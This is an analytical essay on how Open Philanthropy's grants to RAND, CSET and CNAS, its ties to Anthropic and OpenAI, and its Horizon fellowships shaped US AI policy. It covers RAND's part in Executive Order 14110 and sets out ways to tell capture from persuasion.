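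It was also a fairly safe way to disagree, because a finding that current models add little risk is compatible with worrying about future models and funding more tests. By February 2025, as Berger and Oehlsen point out, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that their models were getting close to being able to help design biological weapons. A harder test of independence would be whether the funder renewed a grant after RAND or CNAS published a report urging Congress to reject a bill the funder supports.

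### Rules and disclosure

All three institutions defended their independence to Politico in 2023. Baker said CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, although Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor. Hiday said RAND had "strict guidelines" that prevented funders from influencing its analysis or results. Alexa Whaley said CNAS took no institutional positions on policy and accepted money from many sources as long as the purpose fitted its mission.

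CSET made the broadest promise of independence, covering both the choice of projects and the conclusions. RAND's guidelines, as Hiday described them, protect a study's conclusions but not the choice of what to study. Under the CNAS policy, no donor can buy the institute's endorsement, but its researchers take positions under their own names, and a donor can fund one of them directly, as Open Philanthropy did with Scharre.

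RAND's rules also don't cover work that isn't formally RAND's. RAND now states that it does not advocate for specific policies. In April 2023, the month of the first large AI gift, its researcher Jeff Alstott sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups. He told them that it was "not a RAND report" and that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Hiday confirmed the email to Politico but said that the document wasn't final and that the funder's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. That may be true, but a rule that prevents donors from influencing RAND's reports does little for people who receive other documents from its experts.

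The institutions' disclosure of their funding is decent but incomplete. RAND names everyone who gave at least $100,000 in 2025, but not how much each gave. It names Coefficient Giving as the adviser on an unrestricted gift from the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages money for donors, but names no adviser for a gift for specified purposes from the same trust. CSET gives the size of its gifts in ranges. Readers who want exact sums have to go to Coefficient Giving, which publishes the amount of each grant it lists.

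### Other paymasters

An institution that refused Open Philanthropy's money would have to find other donors, and they have interests too. CSET's recent supporters include a chipmaker, Nvidia, and two defense contractors, Leidos and Forterra. A defense firm that funds a report on military technology may profit directly if officials buy more of it. Foreign governments have interests in American policy that may conflict with the public's. Open Philanthropy had no product to sell and no territory to defend, which is an advantage over these donors. But a company usually wants something narrow that readers can guess, while a donor with a theory of how AI might end civilization has views on a much wider range of policy.

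RAND gets most of its money from the federal government, which it also advises. Federal agencies supplied $334.2 million, or 71%, of the $469.7 million that RAND reports for 2025 after subtracting subcontracts and research it started itself. More than half of that federal money came from the Army, the Air Force and other national security agencies. Foundations and contributions supplied $91.4 million, about six times as much as the private sector ($2.9 million) and foreign governments and international organizations ($11.8 million) combined. If Open Philanthropy was right that the national security establishment was too fixed on technological superiority, philanthropic money may have let RAND study questions that its usual clients wouldn't have paid for.

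Some critics see little difference between the billionaires who fund this work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, another of CSET's donors.

### Ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy compares less favorably with corporate donors when its ties to AI companies are considered. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the grants to these institutions, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic later hired Karnofsky. In September 2023, Matheny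 became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI are older. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from then until 2021. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana.

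In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million for its president, Matheny, to allocate. Muehlhauser, who recommended the gift, was a director of Anthropic, and Matheny had just become an Anthropic trustee. Open Philanthropy's published explanation for the gift mentions neither man's role at Anthropic.

The replies mainly address personal gain. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funder or its grantees. Hiday called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee" and said RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts. Moskovitz said he had invested to promote safety and would put any returns into philanthropy. If all of this is true, nobody stood to profit personally from RAND's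 advice, but people can be loyal to a company without having a financial stake in it.

Whether the ties matter also depends on which policies help Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licenses would entrench the few companies able to comply with them. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and leave smaller ones alone. Much depends on where the threshold lies, because a rule that comes to cover a company's challengers as they grow can protect the company even while costing it money. But on licenses, at least, Muehlhauser wasn't taking Anthropic's side. He supported them in 2023, while Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, publicly opposed them because they looked like "picking winners."

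In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. The stake is probably worth billions now. Anthropic's value rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion little more than a year later (Fortune, 2026), and reached $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). If the $500 million estimate dates from March 2025, the same holding would now be worth about $14 billion. If Anthropic's value had already tripled by the time of the estimate, the figure would be nearer $5 billion. Any sales, and the new shares Anthropic has issued since, would lower both figures.

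The transfer removed Moskovitz's private profit but not the incentive to favor Anthropic. A charity with $5 billion to $14 billion in one company gains or loses $500 million to $1.4 billion when the share price moves by 10%. By comparison, Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in all of 2025. Its staff could believe that a richer charity would do more good and therefore prefer, perhaps without noticing, policies that benefit Anthropic. The incentive is much weaker for an analyst at CNAS, who would have to connect a policy to Anthropic's share price, then to the charity's budget, and then to the next grant.

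Selling the shares would end the direct conflict, but other money from Anthropic may still go to the same causes. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving is among the organizations that could receive large sums from the company's staff. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the market value of the companies being scrutinized.

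A think tank that takes Coefficient Giving's money may soon be funded partly by Anthropic's success, even if it would never accept money from the company itself. Shared wealth doesn't guarantee agreement, though. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 Anthropic was in an "acrimonious split" with the safety movement that had helped create it.

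## How the funding reached Washington policy, and the charge of capture

Critics accuse Open Philanthropy of capture, meaning it gained enough influence over advisers or officials to make policy serve its aims at the public's expense. They point to the advice RAND gave the White House, to people who moved from funded institutions into government, and to policymakers' interest in catastrophic risks. Public records and press reports document the advice and the job moves fairly well, but the claim that the money changed what policymakers worried about is mostly inference.

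### RAND and Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110*, which Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies developing the most powerful AI models to report their training plans, security measures and test results to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped write the order.

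Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized Politico's findings in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which covers safety and security and contains the reporting rules. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts may be accurate, since a think tank can recommend a provision by suggesting wording for it.

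Politico also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about the organization's AI work. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism's ideas after taking Open Philanthropy's money (Schreckinger, 2023, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*). Brendan Bordelon, who broke the story, told Schreckinger that it wasn't necessarily uncommon for former White House staff to keep advising the government from a think tank. He thought their links to an ideological movement associated with the top AI companies were a bigger problem.

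Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND center that Open Philanthropy helped fund, told VentureBeat that Politico had made ordinary work sound like a conspiracy. He said advising policymakers is "literally what we do." Nevo's team had written a report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The order required companies to report how they protected their weights. But Nevo said his team hadn't known about the order, and that the White House had secured voluntary commitments on the subject months before the report.

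Cruz claimed more specifically that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that Alstott, a RAND official, had given Congress. They appear in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed the order.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and identify customers who may be training powerful AI | Made owners report large clusters and planned identity checks for foreign customers, but set no security rules for clusters |
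| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Made developers above the same threshold report their protections, but set no minimum standard |
| Require independent assessments, with the option of holding back unsafe models | Made developers report the results of safety tests, with no outside approval |
| Create a safe harbor in which companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing comparable in section 4 |
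| Make suppliers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that produce it identify their customers | Told officials to write screening standards, including checks on customers, and encourage suppliers to adopt them |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length | Told agencies to make the researchers they fund buy from suppliers that follow the screening framework |

Cruz's claim is too strong. The order contained weaker versions of four recommendations, reduced the independent assessments to a reporting duty, and had no safe harbor in the section that RAND reportedly worked on. Some details also differed. The order covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A leading AI chip of the time could perform about 10¹⁵, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to qualify, ten times the number Alstott suggested.

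Both documents use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is better evidence of a link but doesn't show who suggested the number to whom. Alstott had worked at the White House and could have been recommending to the Senate what officials already planned. The White House also left out his most demanding idea, which was to hold back unsafe models. Officials may have disagreed with it or concluded that the president couldn't do it without Congress.

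The letter also mislabels Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies, when Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of its money. It describes section 4 as a plan to control speech, but most of the section concerns weapons, infrastructure and the security of AI systems.

Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in drafting the order and to name everyone who had advised the government on it. RAND doesn't seem to have published a reply. The closest thing to one appeared in September 2025 in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, where a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. This is compatible with Matheny's earlier acknowledgment, which was about RAND's help and not necessarily his own.

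Donald Trump had already revoked the order in January 2025 and told officials to end all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Any provisions RAND had won in the order were in force for less than 15 months.

In December 2023, leading Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was planning an AI research partnership with RAND. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that they criticized NIST for a lack of transparency and for failing to announce a competition for grants connected with its new AI Safety Institute. They also doubted the quality of AI safety research by outside groups. These complaints about procedure and research quality could be justified even if nobody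 had captured NIST.

### People on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and other nonprofit organizations, which usually keep paying them. Agencies use it for jobs that need rare skills. In July 2024 Cruz asked the Commerce Department how many AI staff it had obtained this way, in another letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He pointed out that agencies had hired only 150 people for AI roles but had completed every task the AI order set for its first 180 days, and that they don't have to report such loans to the government's central personnel office. That is a good reason to ask which people did the work, but the letter doesn't identify them.

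More is known about Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity and whom Matheny brought into the White House under the Act. Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained and reported in April 2026 show that Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits and that the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost rather than Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's contribution was building the center where both men had worked.

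Buchanan later helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The Examiner presents this as a policy that Anthropic supported, and Moskovitz was an investor in Anthropic. But its evidence of Anthropic's support is a letter the company sent to the Trump administration in 2025, after Biden left office. Anthropic may well have favored the restrictions earlier, since they hold back its Chinese rivals, but people who worried about China's military could favor them too.

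Buchanan told the Examiner that he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He said he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts. The Examiner does not report that CSET or its donor instructed Buchanan.

Open Philanthropy's money helped place fellows in the offices of senators working on AI legislation. In 2022 Open Philanthropy "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in government and think tanks, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. By October 2023 the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses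 for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the program didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. The evidence on screening is mixed. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates didn't need to share any particular worldview.

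Senators' offices said that the senators made their own decisions. The House Science Committee's actions lend this some support. The committee had a Horizon fellow in October 2023, and two months later its leaders criticized NIST's plans to work with RAND, so having a fellow evidently didn't make it friendly to the rest of the network. A fellow could still influence details of a bill that senior staff don't have time to check.

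Some of the movement into government was deliberate. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists, quoted by Fox News, Matheny called government jobs "low-hanging fruit" and said that even fairly junior ones could bring "incredible influence." RAND's spokesperson said Matheny was interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service. Many causes encourage their supporters to work in government, and this becomes capture only if the recruits put the cause ahead of the officials and the public they work for.

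### Distant risks and present harms

Deborah Raji told Politico that a focus on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would attempt AI legislation once and then stop paying attention. If so, whoever persuaded lawmakers to start with catastrophic risks could keep other problems off the agenda for years.

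A Washington researcher quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* said that constant repetition had led policymakers to skip the question "Is there risk?" The researcher spoke anonymously to avoid losing funding. Bordelon told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the subject it wanted studied, but that its money made people reluctant to publicly criticize the focus on existential risk. This evidence is thin, but people who fear losing their funding are unlikely to provide stronger evidence.

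RAND helped write the 2023 order, so its contents are a useful test of whether catastrophic risks crowded out other problems. The order set out principles on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, directed officials to study ways of labeling AI-generated content, and urged agencies to stop dominant firms from shutting out competitors. Cruz complained that the Biden administration cared too much about misinformation and discrimination. But the reports the order required from AI developers mainly concerned security and dangerous capabilities, so Raji could fairly say that catastrophic risks received firmer treatment.

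Raji warned that licensing would entrench the leading AI companies, and Mike Levine replied that it would burden them. Both could be right at different times. Suppose a license costs $20 million a year, which is 1% of AI spending for a company that spends $2 billion a year and 20% for one that spends $100 million. If the smaller company is exempt because its models fall below the licensing threshold, it gains an advantage over the leader. Once it wants to train a model above the threshold, it needs a license too, which the leader can afford much more easily.

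Alstott's threshold of 10²⁶ operations supports Levine at first, because Alstott described it as several times more than anyone had used to train a model, but a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Alstott's April 2023 licensing proposal was also meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. If that meant stopping companies from publishing powerful models, it would have protected OpenAI and Anthropic from rivals that give their models away.

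The companies' behavior doesn't settle the question. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it. Later, OpenAI wrote in favor of overriding state AI regulations, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes corporate influence on government. A company that expected regulation to protect it would have less reason to want state rules overridden, though it might still prefer a single federal license to fifty sets of them.

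### How the charge changed

The critics Politico quoted in 2023 were mostly academics and ethics watchdogs. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing Politico's first investigation in an article for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" in Washington. "Covertly" describes the fellowships more fairly than the grants, because the fellowships came through another organization, while Open Philanthropy published the amounts of its grants.

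By 2025 the charge of capture came mainly from the right and from opponents of AI regulation. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, attacked what he called a "doomer industrial complex." A defender of effective altruism told Roytburg (2025) that the world wasn't prepared for advanced AI or for serious nuclear and biological risks, and should do more to prevent disaster. The Revolving Door Project says Sacks stood to gain from deregulation. The Examiner's investigation followed in April 2026, a month after Sacks left his post.

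Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, mapped $2.9 billion in funding for the network. That total includes projections as well as past grants, so it doesn't measure what donors have spent. The $163 million in known grants to established institutions would be less than 6% of it.

The earlier and later critics cite much of the same evidence but disagree about the result. Raji feared that the network would help leading AI companies by steering Congress toward rules that suited them. Sacks and other opponents of regulation think it burdens AI companies and slows American progress. The same institutions could do both through different policies, but a critic needs to say which policy served the donor and how.

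Events in 2026 also make it harder to attribute federal interest in AI safety mainly to Open Philanthropy's money. Despite having revoked Biden's order, the Trump administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the accelerationists, who want faster AI development with fewer rules, as losing influence. CSIS, which once received a small grant from Open Philanthropy, thought the accelerationists were still in charge, because the order Trump signed in June 2026 only invited companies to share models with advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House insisted it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

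This administration had little reason to help the movement. CSIS attributes the administration's action to rapid developments in AI and cybersecurity. Funded experts may still have influenced the choices, since RAND told Fox News it was working on parts of Trump's AI plan, including the testing of AI systems. But officials who disliked the movement considered one of its favorite policies anyway, which suggests that the problem had become harder to ignore.

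### Schmidt and the AI companies

Others helped pay for government expertise before Open Philanthropy did. Cruz's July 2024 letter cites Politico's 2022 reporting that Eric Schmidt used the Personnel Act to fund his associates' placement in the White House science office. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund technology fellows in Congress. These programs address a shortage of specialists, but they let private donors influence which specialists officials get to know.

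AI companies and their leaders have more direct ways to influence government. According to the Revolving Door Project, Altman gave $1 million to Trump's second inaugural fund and joined him the day after the inauguration to announce Stargate, a data center project. In December 2025, shortly after OpenAI wrote in favor of overriding state AI regulations, Trump ordered agencies to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the order, just as Alstott's testimony doesn't prove that RAND controlled Biden's order.

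Investors and executives also spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Open Philanthropy gave CSET about that much in total, and its six AI gifts to RAND added up to less than a third of it. But Washington had few AI policy specialists, and Open Philanthropy paid for many of them, so it could still have had a large effect with less money.

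### Telling capture from persuasion

RAND's wording could end up in a presidential order through capture, persuasion or a shortage of experts, so finding it there doesn't show which was responsible. RAND's drafts would be more informative if the White House released them with its own earlier versions and the comments it received. Those records would suggest capture if officials had kept RAND's wording despite objections from their own specialists that they couldn't answer, and persuasion if officials had tested the wording against other proposals and changed it where critics had a point.

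Researchers could study the fellowships by comparing congressional offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Suppose ten offices get fellows and six of them later sponsor bills on catastrophic AI risks. If five of ten similar offices without fellows do the same, the fellows probably made little difference. If only one does, the fellows probably mattered, though perhaps only by supplying knowledge the offices lacked. If offices with fellows from programs funded by other donors sponsored the same bills, expertise would be a likelier explanation than the donor's influence.

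Open Philanthropy's changes of mind offer another test of whether its grantees were independent. By 2023, for example, Luke Muehlhauser had tentatively turned against chipmaking subsidies. If grantees' advice had shifted the same way soon afterward, without new evidence, that would suggest they were following the donor. If they had kept recommending subsidies and still received new grants, that would be good evidence of independence.

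Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, and that he hoped programs like Horizon would one day be unnecessary. If the network's influence comes mainly from the shortage of such experts, it should decline as agencies and congressional offices hire them. If officials still deferred to the same donor's grantees once they had enough experts, the shortage would no longer explain their deference.
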